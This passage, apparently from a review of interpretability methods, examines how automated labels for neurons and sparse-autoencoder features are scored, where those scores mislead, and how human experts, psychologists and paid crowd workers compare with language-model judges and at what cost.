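| Correlation, top and random texts | OpenAI's simulation score | 88% | 60% |
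| Difference in average activation | Similar measures in the MAIA and SASC tests | 60% | 99% |
| Precision | Some tests on generated pictures | 46% | 100% |
| F1 | Huang and colleagues | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | Some work on image models | 99% | 100% |

Only 5 of the 18 measures passed both tests: F1, correlation on an ordinary sample, the overlap measure, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

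Detection and simulation scores often miss labels that are too broad, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in one text in 1,000, and its label fits all of those texts plus an equal number in which the feature is inactive, giving the label a precision of 0.5. A detection test with 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones will include an average of 0.05 inactive texts that fit the label. About 19 tests in 20 will include none, so the label will score as well as a perfect one. A label that missed half of the active texts would be easier to detect, because its accuracy would fall from 1 to 0.75.

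Tests that use texts or pictures written from the label have the opposite bias and favor narrow labels.

The choice of measure also matters for real labels. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation scored 0.88 with an ordinary sample, the best result, and 0.66 with a sample of top and random inputs.

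Expertise doesn't help a judge who sees only top-activating examples. A thoughtful person might wonder why every example for the label "animal" is a pet, but if asked only whether the label fits, they would be correct to say yes. If the screen also showed a bear and a monkey marked as inactive, almost anyone would notice that the label is too broad, and a language model probably would too. Judges therefore need to see near misses, meaning inputs that fit the label or come close to it but don't activate the neuron. Agents such as InterpAgent already write texts of this kind.

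### Many features with the same label

An accurate label can still fail to tell a reader which feature it describes, because several features can share the same description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this problem descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature needs several descriptions.

McCann reanalyzed 722 SAE features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labeled the features by hand for an earlier project, using only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the most common label, "plural nouns", to 101 features across many layers.

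McCann measures the loss in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The information that a label provides is, on average:

log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) × log₂ nₐ

Here N is the number of features and nₐ is the number that share label a. A unique label leaves no uncertainty, while "plural nouns", which 101 features share, leaves log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. Labels leave an average of 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. On average, then, a label provides 6.65 of the 9.5 bits a reader needs to identify a feature, or 70 percent.

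The 70 percent figure may not hold outside this collection. Many of the collection's most common labels are about singular and plural grammar, including "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", so its features are probably more alike than a random selection would be. Some repeated labels may also be correct, because a model can represent the same thing in several layers.

Detection tests a label against one feature at a time, so its scores can't reveal that two features active on the same texts share a label. McCann proves that two such features must get the same score. But features with the same label often differ in which texts activate them. According to the experts' notes, some "plural nouns" features are active in algebra or in scientific writing. Detection should give "plural nouns" a low score for a feature that is active only in algebra, because random passages contain many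 other plural nouns. It would be less likely to separate two features for different kinds of contract, because few random passages contain any contract.

To test for collisions directly, McCann proposes a discrimination score:

1. Researchers find the features that are active on the most similar texts.
2. They choose pairs of texts in which one activates only the feature being tested and the other activates only its neighbor.
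3. A language model rates how well each text fits the label.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which the correct text gets the higher rating.

A label that describes both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann has not yet tried the test on real labels.

Human labelers can make this error too, since experts wrote all the labels in the study. They had often noticed more than they wrote down. Their labels averaged three words, but of the 70 features with extra notes, 39 had qualifications in those notes, such as "mostly" or "except". Longer labels would have preserved some of these distinctions. But labelers who see only one feature's examples can't know what similar features respond to, so they would need to see those features side by side.

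McCann expects automated labeling to give different features similar labels even more often, but did not measure this. He et al. give some support for this expectation, having found that Neuronpedia's automated labels for unrelated features were sometimes very similar.

### What a feature makes the model say

A label such as "years" describes the text that activates a neuron. Someone who wants to change how a model handles years also needs to know whether the model uses that neuron to handle them.

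Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron represents the year in a prompt by copying its activation from one prompt to another. A model that reads "The year after 2000 is" should answer 2001. They recorded the neuron's activation on that prompt and copied it into the model while it read "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough, so they also changed groups of neurons. They picked the groups in three ways: by GPT-4's labels, at random, and by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept. The tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons picked by label had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons picked by activation had far more effect in every case. Since picking neurons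 by activation worked, the labels' failure can't be due only to the way GPT-2 XL spreads information over many neurons.

Paulo and colleagues use the term "output features" for features that are easier to describe by their effects. One such feature makes a model write words about reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next, and its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance.

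To find output features, they developed intervention scoring:

1. The model continues a prompt as usual.
2. It continues the same prompt again while the researchers change the feature's activation.
3. A second language model calculates how probable the label is as a description of each continuation.
4. The score is the logarithm of this probability for the altered text minus the logarithm for the ordinary text, averaged over many prompts.

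Suppose the label "words about reputation" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 50 after altered text. The ratio is 20, so the score is ln 20, or about 3. An irrelevant label would be about equally likely after both texts, so it would score about 0.

A large enough change to any feature can make it look easy to describe, because the model may produce the same output every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how much the change shifts the model's next-word predictions. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than random ones. Many features that did badly on tests such as detection had effects that were easy to describe.

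A patient person might find an output feature from ordinary examples by noticing what tends to follow the marked words. This is difficult because the model's prediction often differs from the word that actually follows. The experiment's altered continuations may make the pattern obvious to either a person or a language model.

### Good scores for random networks

Researchers often take high label scores as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models after replacing the learned numbers with random ones of similar size. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version kept the original embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, and another randomized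 these as well.

In the control, a trained model received fresh random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. Scores for the trained and randomized models were similar, and both were far above the control.

The paper shows its overall results as graphs, but it also prints scores for 16 randomly chosen features from each version of the largest model. These are the averages, measured as AUC:

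| Version of Pythia 6.9B | All 16 features | Six features from late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Randomized, original embeddings | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Randomized, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.46 |

These samples are too small to show that random networks score higher, but they are consistent with the larger result. A random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, so an SAE can find that pattern. In the fully randomized model, one feature was active on the word "vegetables", and its label, which described this, scored 0.96.

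The label is correct, so a person who looked at the examples would have no reason to reject it. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned something about vegetables. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to run the same analysis on a randomized network and compare the results.

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the average scores didn't reflect. Features of the randomized models were usually active on one token or a few, while those in later layers of trained models covered a wider range. Some trained features were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which suggests that they represent more abstract ideas. A person who browsed enough features from both kinds of model might notice this. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that SAEs find something real in trained models, but the result doesn't rule out that they do.

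In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Its labels averaged 0.88 on detection, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. The researchers also read the texts behind some of the best-scoring features in the restricted SAEs and found clear concepts, such as kindness and future deadlines, so reading examples did not reveal the restriction either.

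The SAE could still learn a good deal under this restriction, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and also reach 0.6 with a completely different direction. When the researchers instead gave random, fixed values to the weights that determine which texts activate each feature, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7, so detection scores can reveal a badly damaged SAE.

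*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper, argues more broadly that researchers should test an explanation of a network against explicit alternatives, because even experiments that change a network's internal activity can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

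Some of the labels printed by Heap and colleagues contain errors that a person could catch from the examples alone. One feature of a randomized model is active on part of the name "Ethel" in at least four of its five examples, but its label, which scored 0.94, describes an organization or place where people gather. Two of the examples concern a professional association that had honored a woman named Ethel, so the explainer may have described the surrounding text instead of the marked word. For a feature of the trained model, all five examples mention Procter & Gamble, but the label describes only short fragments of words. It scored 0.71.

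## Whether human judges add independent validation

Models now write far more labels than anyone could read, but people could still check a sample. This is the most practical way to keep people involved, because someone who judges 400 randomly chosen labels can estimate the share of bad ones to within about 5 percentage points, whether the full set contains 10,000 labels or 50 million. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three interpretability researchers as they judged features and labels, and each judgment took less than a minute on average. At that speed, 400 labels would take one person about five hours.

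A human check could also catch mistakes that the explainer and the scoring model share. Kim and colleagues call automated labeling a self-referential loop, because if both models miss something, the score won't reflect it. A human-checked sample would help researchers correct for this across the whole collection. If people rejected a third of a sample of labels that a model had passed, researchers could expect about a third of the other labels it passed to be bad too.

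Human judges add independent validation only if they sometimes disagree with the model and are right when they do. Judges who always agree with it just duplicate its judgments, and those who disagree because they are careless or have too little information add errors. Several studies have compared human and automated judges, but none tested volunteers. Their human judges were researchers, paid annotators from a university and psychologists.

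### Where people and models agree

Some of the closest agreement comes from a test that doesn't use labels. In the intruder test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a judge reads five short passages and picks the odd one out. Four of them activate the feature with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active words in the four passages are highlighted. The intruder has about as many highlighted words, chosen at random, so the amount of highlighting doesn't reveal which passage is the intruder. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

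Two EleutherAI researchers who wrote the study also served as its human judges, testing 56 SAE features from a small language model. Their average accuracy was 65 percent, rising to 78 percent when the passages came from the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80 percent for a third of the features and below 30 percent for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test and mostly did well or badly on the same features as the humans. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the features rather than their exact scores, was 0.85. This is high given that each feature's human score came from only 10 to 20 trials. In 15 trials, a feature with a true accuracy of 65 percent could easily score 53 or 77 percent.

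People usually scored higher than Claude. The researchers considered this good news because it suggests that language models weren't using convoluted patterns that people can't see.

On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the first judge's and 0.69 with the second's, so Claude was about as good a substitute for the first judge as the second judge was, but a noticeably worse substitute for the second. These figures are less certain because each feature had only three to five trials, so a single answer could change its score by 20 points or more.

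The study supports using a model instead of a person to judge whether a feature has a recognizable pattern. It doesn't show that either can tell whether a label describes the pattern correctly, because the judges never read a label. Scores that depend on labels correlated less strongly with the human results, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Bad labels may explain part of the difference, since a person can recognize a pattern that the explainer failed to put into words.

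In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on both labeling features and predicting their activations. They had developed a way to train SAEs with less overlap between features, and wanted to know whether GPT-5-mini could replace human judges in evaluating the results. They recruited three paid annotators at a university, all with high-school-level English. For each of 30 features, the annotators read the same activating passages as the explainer and wrote their own label. They then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature.

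The annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 percent of the time, or all but about 12 of each person's 450 predictions. Yet Jin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.74 between the human and automated scores, with individual annotators at 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86.

### Why a high match rate can hide a lower correlation

The match rate counts individual predictions, while the correlation compares scores. When nearly all predictions are right, nearly all scores are close to perfect, so a few disagreements can change which features rank highest.

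Suppose a person and a model each judge 15 passages for each of 30 features. Both get a perfect score on 20 features and make the same single mistake on four. Only the person makes a mistake on three others, and only the model makes one on the last three. They give the same answer for 444 of the 450 passages, or 98.7 percent. But the correlation between their scores is only 0.44, because they agree on only four of the ten features where either made a mistake.

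Easy passages also raise the match rate. In Jin and colleagues' example from the model's version of the task, the label is about words for round or circular shapes. Nine of the 15 passages mention nothing round, and any careful reader would reject them. Two judges who agreed on those nine and answered the other six at random would still match 80 percent of the time. The only difficult passage may be the one about the "eleventh round" of a racing series, which uses the word in a different sense.

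A match rate of 97 percent is reassuring if researchers want to know whether most labels lead to sensible predictions, but it is less useful for ranking similar SAEs. Three of the five types of SAE in the study had average scores between 0.920 and 0.924, and 30 features are too few to show whether human judges would rank those three in the same order. Jin and colleagues concluded only that their method did not significantly affect interpretability, and that conclusion doesn't require a judge precise enough to rank similar SAEs.

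The models also agreed with each other more closely than with people. When GPT-5 judged the same labels, its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE. In the intruder test, Claude's correlation was 0.91 with another language model, QwQ 32B, and 0.84 with people. The models may be more consistent than people, or they may share some mistakes, so a second model is a weaker check than these correlations suggest.

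The choice of features can also make agreement look stronger. *From Input to Output*, a paper from September 2026, tested the judge behind DAFI, the agent that investigates what activates a feature and what the feature does, and explains how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to "tourism" and makes the model more likely to write the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The judge, a language model, rates each explanation from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more passes.

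Two researchers experienced with SAEs rated 40 of the explanations without seeing the model's ratings or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's. Their pass decisions matched the model's on 38 and 37 of the 40 explanations, and matched each other on 37.

The team chose these 40 features to cover low, middle and high ratings rather than sampling them at random, and judges can agree on the order of such a varied set more easily than on that of many similar features. The team also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, re-rate all the eligible explanations from a set of 250 features. It made the same pass decision as the original judge 80 percent of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The two comparisons used different features, so they don't show that people agree with the judge more than another model does.

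The researchers agreed less on a finer question. They classified each feature by whether its input and output had the same meaning, had different but related meanings, or had no clear connection. They chose the same category for 28 of the 40 features, or 70 percent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

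Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.83 for the researchers' pass decisions but 0.58 for the three categories. *From Input to Output* relies on these categories for one of its main findings, that about 71 percent of features have an output that differs in meaning from their input. The boundaries between the categories are easy to dispute. The paper counts a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as having one meaning, but counts one that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code" and "statutes" as having two related meanings.

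### Where psychologists disagreed with the model

People and models differed much more in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, in which researchers looked for features that control a language model's apparent personality. They changed the strength of each candidate feature, asked the model how it would behave in various situations, and compared its answers. One feature made the answers steadily more extraverted, from "kind and respectful" to "full of energy and enthusiasm". Another was active mainly on descriptions of conscientious behavior, but the model answered that it would "remain calm and focused" at every strength. A good judge should keep the first feature and reject the second.

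Three psychologists and a large language model, Qwen3-235B, judged 723 candidates. The psychologists worked separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. These are the results:

| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The model selected 286 features, of which the psychologists kept only 103 (36 percent). Those 103 were 75 percent of all the features the psychologists kept. A random selection of 286 would have included about 55 of the psychologists' features, so the model's judgments did contain information.

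The simple match rate again overstates agreement. The model and the psychologists made the same decision on 505 of the 723 features, or 70 percent, but because both rejected most features, they would have agreed on 56 percent by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.31. Before their discussion, the psychologists' agreement with one another averaged 0.74 on a similar statistic for three judges.

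The model was instructed to be conservative and reject a feature if unsure, but it kept twice as many as the psychologists. The psychologists may have noticed that some of the changes in the answers had little to do with personality, or they may have applied a stricter standard. The study treats the psychologists' consensus as correct and does not separately test the 183 features that only the model kept.

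The researchers concluded that the model was a useful assistant but that people were still essential for precision. Their final workflow is close to the plan of checking a sample, except that a psychologist audits every judgment the model makes. A random sample of the 286 choices would have shown that the psychologists rejected most of them, but someone had to look at every choice to find and remove all 183 rejected ones.

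If people checked only the features the model kept, they would have 60 percent fewer to read, but they would miss the 35 good features it rejected, a quarter of the psychologists' total. A check therefore needs to include some of the features the model rejected.

### What the experts in DECODE caught and missed

Kim and colleagues wanted to know which part of the process had failed when a label was bad. They built DECODE, an interactive tool that shows a feature's activating examples together with labels from three different language models and the scores for each label. The user puts each feature in one of five categories:

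- Incoherent splitting means that two features divide one concept between them with no sensible boundary.
- Well-explained means that the labels describe the pattern in the examples.
- Missed syntax means that the labels leave out a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix.
- Missed context means that the labels leave out a shared topic, field or tone.
- Noisy activation means that the examples have no coherent pattern to describe.

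Missed syntax and missed context are faults in the labels, but a better label would not fix incoherent splitting or noisy activation, because those come from the SAE.

The three experts had one to three years of experience in interpretability research. Each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Together, they assigned final categories to 233 features by hand, and a simple classifier learned from their decisions and categorized the rest.

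Kim and colleagues compared the results for these 233 features with a set of reference answers. They also tested a rule that used only the automated scores and the similarity between features, with no human judgment. The table shows how many of the features in three of the categories each method identified. The experts' figures include some features that the classifier categorized for them.

| Reference category | Found by the automated rule | Found by individual experts |
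|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Well-explained | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy activation | 10% | 67–87% |

The experts were much better than the automated rule at recognizing features with no coherent pattern. The rule put 58 percent of these features in the well-explained category. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people can find faults that don't show up in automated scores. However, the rule by default accepted labels with an average score above 0.35, even though guessing would score 0.5, so a stricter rule might have caught more of the noisy features.

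Some features that look noisy may have several meanings. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features might need their own category. An expert who finds no single pattern has noticed a problem but may not have explained it correctly.

The experts missed most cases of incoherent splitting. The automated rule found more because it flagged any feature that was similar enough to another, but the table doesn't count its false alarms. When an expert did find a case, the side-by-side display was essential. In one case, a feature seemed to be active on every word beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state", which activated its neighbor. Both labels were accurate, so nobody who checked them one at a time would have seen a problem.

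One expert also found it easier to overlook patterns in the form of words than patterns in meaning. The classifier had to generalize from the very few cases of missed syntax or missed context that the experts identified. It put 70 features in the missed syntax category based on three decisions one expert made by hand, and 1,187 based on six by another.

The overall accuracy figures show the same problem. Kim and colleagues averaged F1 scores across the five categories. The automated rule scored 0.36, and the individual experts scored between 0.37 and 0.41. But the decisions experts made by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while those the classifier made for them scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The test was hard for the classifier because the tool was designed to send ambiguous features to the experts. Even so, the result suggests that a few human judgments may not extend reliably to a large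 collection. Checking a sample can show how common bad labels are without showing which unchecked labels are bad.

Combining all three experts' decisions raised the score to 0.62, mostly because a feature that one expert hadn't inspected had usually been inspected by another, so a human decision could replace the classifier's. Across the three sessions, these replacements corrected 158 more categories than they made wrong. Majority votes on the 33 features that at least two experts had inspected added a net gain of only 9. The experts agreed moderately, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.66, and differed mainly in how much disorder they would accept before calling a feature noisy.

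### Who wrote the reference answers

All of these accuracy figures depend on the reference answers, which humans did not produce alone. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors each categorized the 233 features, using the same evidence the experts saw. Claude gave reasons for its choices, which the author consulted before deciding on the final answers. Neither saw the experts' decisions. The work took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, more time than the experts had.

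Kim and colleagues say that the reference answers are a standard for comparison, not independent ground truth. An expert who disagreed with them lost points even if the expert was right. This could happen if Claude had persuaded the author of something false, because the reference answers would then contain that mistake.

The study shows how easily a model's labels can influence a human judge. One of the experts often read the labels before the examples. For one feature, the labels' common theme was "missing", so the expert searched for that idea, found few matches and decided that the labels were wrong. The expert then looked more closely, found phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words, and changed the decision to well-explained. The same expert reversed two other decisions in the same way. The other two experts formed their own idea from the examples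 before reading the labels and did not have this problem.

Players of the Neuronpedia game had raised a similar concern about seeing existing labels too early. In DECODE, the labels made an expert too critical, and the expert rejected good labels while looking for an exact match. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the examples first, then the labels.

The scores had much less influence than the labels. One expert ignored the scores, another said they hardly affected any decision, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment because of them. The experts' decisions were therefore largely independent of the automated scores, but not of the language models that wrote the labels.

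### What agreement proves when both judges see the same examples

Agreement between two judges is strong evidence only if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a person and a model are each right 90 percent of the time about whether a label is correct. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 81 percent of labels and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent and are right in almost 99 percent of those cases. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every label but are wrong on 10 percent of them, so higher agreement can be weaker evidence.

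Judges who see the same examples are likely to share some mistakes, because the examples can be misleading. An early version of the explainer that He and colleagues trained labeled one feature "references to naval ships and their specifications". None of the sentences that a language model wrote from this label activated the feature. The final version's label covered the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, including whether a ship was canceled and what became of it. Every sentence written from that label activated the feature.

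A person or a language model shown only passages about the construction and fate of Royal Navy ships could reasonably accept either label. Agreement between the two would not show that the first label is too broad, and adding many more judges with the same passages would not help.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete, so comparing a model's answer with an expert's is not a complete solution either. This fits the disagreements among the experts in DECODE and the "plural nouns" labels that left out details from the experts' own notes. If an automated label includes something the expert left out, the comparison may count the better label as an error. Using paid crowds also adds noise.

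The agreement in these studies justifies some uses of automated judges. A model can replace a person in the intruder test for most purposes, and it can predict which ordinary passages fit a clear label. The evidence for using models is weaker when a judgment requires a standard, such as how much noise is acceptable or whether an answer really shows more extraversion. People disagree with models on these judgments, and to a lesser extent with one another.

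People are most likely to add independent evidence if they can examine more than the model was given. One of the DECODE experts wanted to type in new text and see whether it activated the feature, because the fixed examples left some questions unanswered. Neuronpedia already lets its users do this. A volunteer who doubted the label about naval ships could enter a sentence about a ship's guns and another about its construction, and compare the activations. An agent can run the same test, so in this case the experiment provides the independent evidence, whether a person or an agent thinks of it.

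## The cost and reliability of crowd judgments

Judges need to see inputs that fit a label but don't activate the neuron, and showing people enough of these is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations*, first released in June 2025 and published in 2026, calculates the cost and shows how to reduce it. Paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged labels for neurons in image models. The researchers scored each label by correlation on ordinary images, the measure that worked best in earlier tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

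### Why a full check costs $600

Each worker saw a label and 15 images and selected the images that matched the label. The researchers then correlated these answers with the neuron's activations.

A worker took about 15 seconds to judge a page of 15 images. The worker received $0.05 per page and Amazon took $0.01, so each judgment cost $0.004. For a single label, having one worker judge all 50,000 photographs in the standard collection the researchers used would cost $200, and having three workers do so would cost $600. Checking a few thousand neurons this way could cost about $1 million.

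A small random sample is cheap but often useless when the labeled feature is rare. If 1 percent of the photographs show dogs, a random sample of 180 will include 1.8 of them on average, and about one sample in six will include none, which makes it impossible to measure how well the label "dogs" fits.

### Letting a model choose the images

The solution was importance sampling, which draws the informative images more often and then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a cheap model identifies the 500 photographs that probably show dogs, and the researchers draw 90 images from those and 90 from the other 49,500. Each likely dog now has 50 times its normal chance of selection, so it counts as 1/50 of an image, while each of the other images counts as about 1.98. After weighting, the 90 likely dogs count as 1.8 images out of 180, or 1 percent, the correct share. The estimate now depends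 on about 90 pictures of dogs, whereas a uniform sample of the same size would include only one or two.

The actual method gives every image its own probability:

q(x) = 0.8 × s(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

Here p(x) is the chance of drawing an image in a random sample, which is the same for every image. The other term, s(x), is proportional to |a(x) × c(x)|, where a(x) is how far the neuron's activation on the image is from its average, and c(x) is how far the image's estimated fit to the label is from its average. The estimate comes from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a phrase. Each answer is weighted by p(x)/q(x). Because a fifth of the draws ignore SigLIP, every image has some chance of selection and no answer can have a weight above five.

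*Beyond Top Activations* reports that importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, but the gain depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. With 180 images per neuron and no rater errors, the average error in the estimated correlation fell from 68 to 9 percent for concepts that SigLIP recognized almost perfectly. For concepts it recognized little better than chance, the error was still 27 percent. Importance sampling therefore saves raters the most work on labels that a model could already judge fairly well without them.

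### How rare concepts turn small error rates into wrong answers

Crowd workers also make mistakes, and these matter most when a concept is rare. The first version of the study put the workers' error rate at 13 percent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a dog. A worker with that error rate would select about 9 of the dog images and about 129 of the other 990, so only about 6 percent of the selected images would show a dog.

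The final version estimates an error rate of 23 percent. The table shows how often an image contains the concept when every rater says it does, assuming that 1 percent of images contain it and that raters make mistakes independently.

| Raters who all say yes | 13 percent error | 23 percent error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 3% |
| Two | 31% | 10% |
| Three | 75% | 27% |

At the higher error rate, three raters who agree are still wrong nearly three times out of four. Real raters would probably do worse, because they tend to make the same mistakes, such as taking a blurred fox for a dog.

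Importance sampling helps with images that are likely to show dogs, but not with ordinary images. If half the images in a group contain the concept, a single yes from a worker with a 23 percent error rate is right 77 percent of the time, and three yeses are right 97 percent of the time. Among the 90 ordinary images in the earlier example, one worker would wrongly see dogs in about 21. After weighting, those mistakes would count as 41 images, while all the images that do show dogs would count as 1.8.

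### Combining several raters

The usual way to combine raters is a majority vote, which treats two votes out of three as a definite yes. The study instead used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present:

P = βL₁ / [βL₁ + (1 − β)L₀]

β is the probability before anyone has looked at the image. L₁ is the probability of getting these particular answers if the concept is present, and L₀ is the probability of getting them if it is absent. For two yeses and one no with a 23 percent error rate, L₁ is 0.77² × 0.23 and L₀ is 0.23² × 0.77.

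If β is 0.05, the value the study used for every image when it left SigLIP out, two yeses and one no give a 15 percent probability that the image fits the label. A majority vote would have recorded a yes. If SigLIP's estimate is already 50 percent, the same answers give 77 percent. These results are the same as for a single yes, because the no cancels one of the yeses.

This method reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3. The researchers also tried allowing for some images being harder than others, but this gave slightly worse results. They suggest that even nine ratings per image may have been too few to estimate each image's difficulty.

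Together, the two techniques made the study about 40 times cheaper. Each label took 540 judgments, with three raters for each of 180 images, and cost $2.16. Checking 1,000 labels therefore cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. The first version of the study reported larger savings from the techniques, of 30 and 5 times, and a lower cost of $0.72 per label with two raters and 90 images.

### How much the raters added

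The researchers tested their methods on ten neurons, using photographs with known categories. With three raters and 180 images, the estimated correlation was off by about 25 percent when it was based on the raters' answers alone, and by about 20 percent when SigLIP, a free automated judge, supplied the starting probabilities. SigLIP alone had about 15 percent more error than the combination, which would put it at roughly 23 percent. At this budget, the crowd was slightly less accurate than SigLIP, and combining them was slightly more accurate than using either alone.

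*Beyond Top Activations* recommends a method based on how many human judgments per label a study can afford. It recommends SigLIP alone for up to about 100 judgments, SigLIP combined with human judgments for 100 to 1,000, and human judgments alone for more than 1,000, which would cost over $4 per label. These thresholds come from common categories of photograph that the researchers chose partly because they were unambiguous. A model would perform less well relative to people on subjects it knows less well.

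Better raters would also help. Agreement among the crowd workers in this test, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, was 0.40, compared with 0.77 among three of the authors. The workers were all based in the United States and already had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 percent.

In the main study their agreement was even lower, at 0.27 for one image model and 0.19 for the other. This was partly due to labels that nobody can look for in a photograph, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which MAIA sometimes returned.

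### Which labels scored highest

The main study compared five labeling methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image models. DnD and MAIA use language models to write free-form labels. The other three methods are simpler and choose labels from a set of concepts. The table shows each method's average correlation across the two image models.

| Labeling method | SigLIP alone | Crowd alone, majority vote | Crowd and SigLIP combined |
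|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.269 | 0.121 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.188 | 0.101 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.161 | 0.087 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| DnD | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think it did so because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of a neuron's activations. MAIA and DnD concentrate on the strongest activations, so their labels are often too specific and vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. MAIA produced the best label for one neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but missed the right concept for others. It had matched human experts in its own test, but that test favored narrow labels.

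SigLIP and the crowd ranked the methods in much the same order. Both rankings have the same first two methods, but DnD is last in SigLIP's and third in the crowd's. The differences among the bottom three are small enough to be chance. SigLIP's ranking matches the last column exactly, but that score includes SigLIP's own estimates, so the crowd alone is a better comparison.

The crowd's noisy ratings confirmed most of the automated ranking but gave a reason to doubt the size of the winner's lead. The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its labels, so SigLIP's scores may be biased toward it. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 43 percent in SigLIP's scores and 20 percent in the crowd's. When the researchers used Bayes' rule without SigLIP, that lead was no longer statistically significant in either image model.

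In a separate test, the researchers used the labels to find neurons that could recognize new image categories. Linear Explanations again did best, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect was small.

All the scores were low, partly because rater errors reduce a correlation, which is why the same labels score 0.121 by majority vote and 0.213 when SigLIP is also used. The scores also depended on the neurons. One responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could describe it well. Another responds almost only to mountain goats, and its labels scored above 0.5.

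### What the workers could not judge

Crowd workers are not experts, and combining their answers can't supply knowledge that none of them has. If a neuron responds to one species of beetle, most workers will recognize a beetle but not the species. They can judge the label "beetle" reliably but have to guess whether the species label fits, so the species label may get a lower score even though it is correct. The researchers warn that a crowd may therefore favor simple descriptions, and that specialized subjects may need expert raters.

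The study also covered only neurons, mostly ones that respond to complete objects, in two models trained on the same photographs. MAIA and DnD might do better on SAE features, which are more often monosemantic, so their strongest examples are more representative of the rest. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that few studies have had people directly compare neurons with such learned features. Because the workers judged what was in a picture, their answers don't measure how a neuron affects the model's output.

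Judging text would take more worker time than judging photographs. A worker can judge about one photograph per second but might need five seconds to read a short excerpt, so the 540 judgments for one label would take 45 minutes instead of 9. An expert in an earlier study needed less than four minutes to write a label.

### Volunteers in place of paid workers

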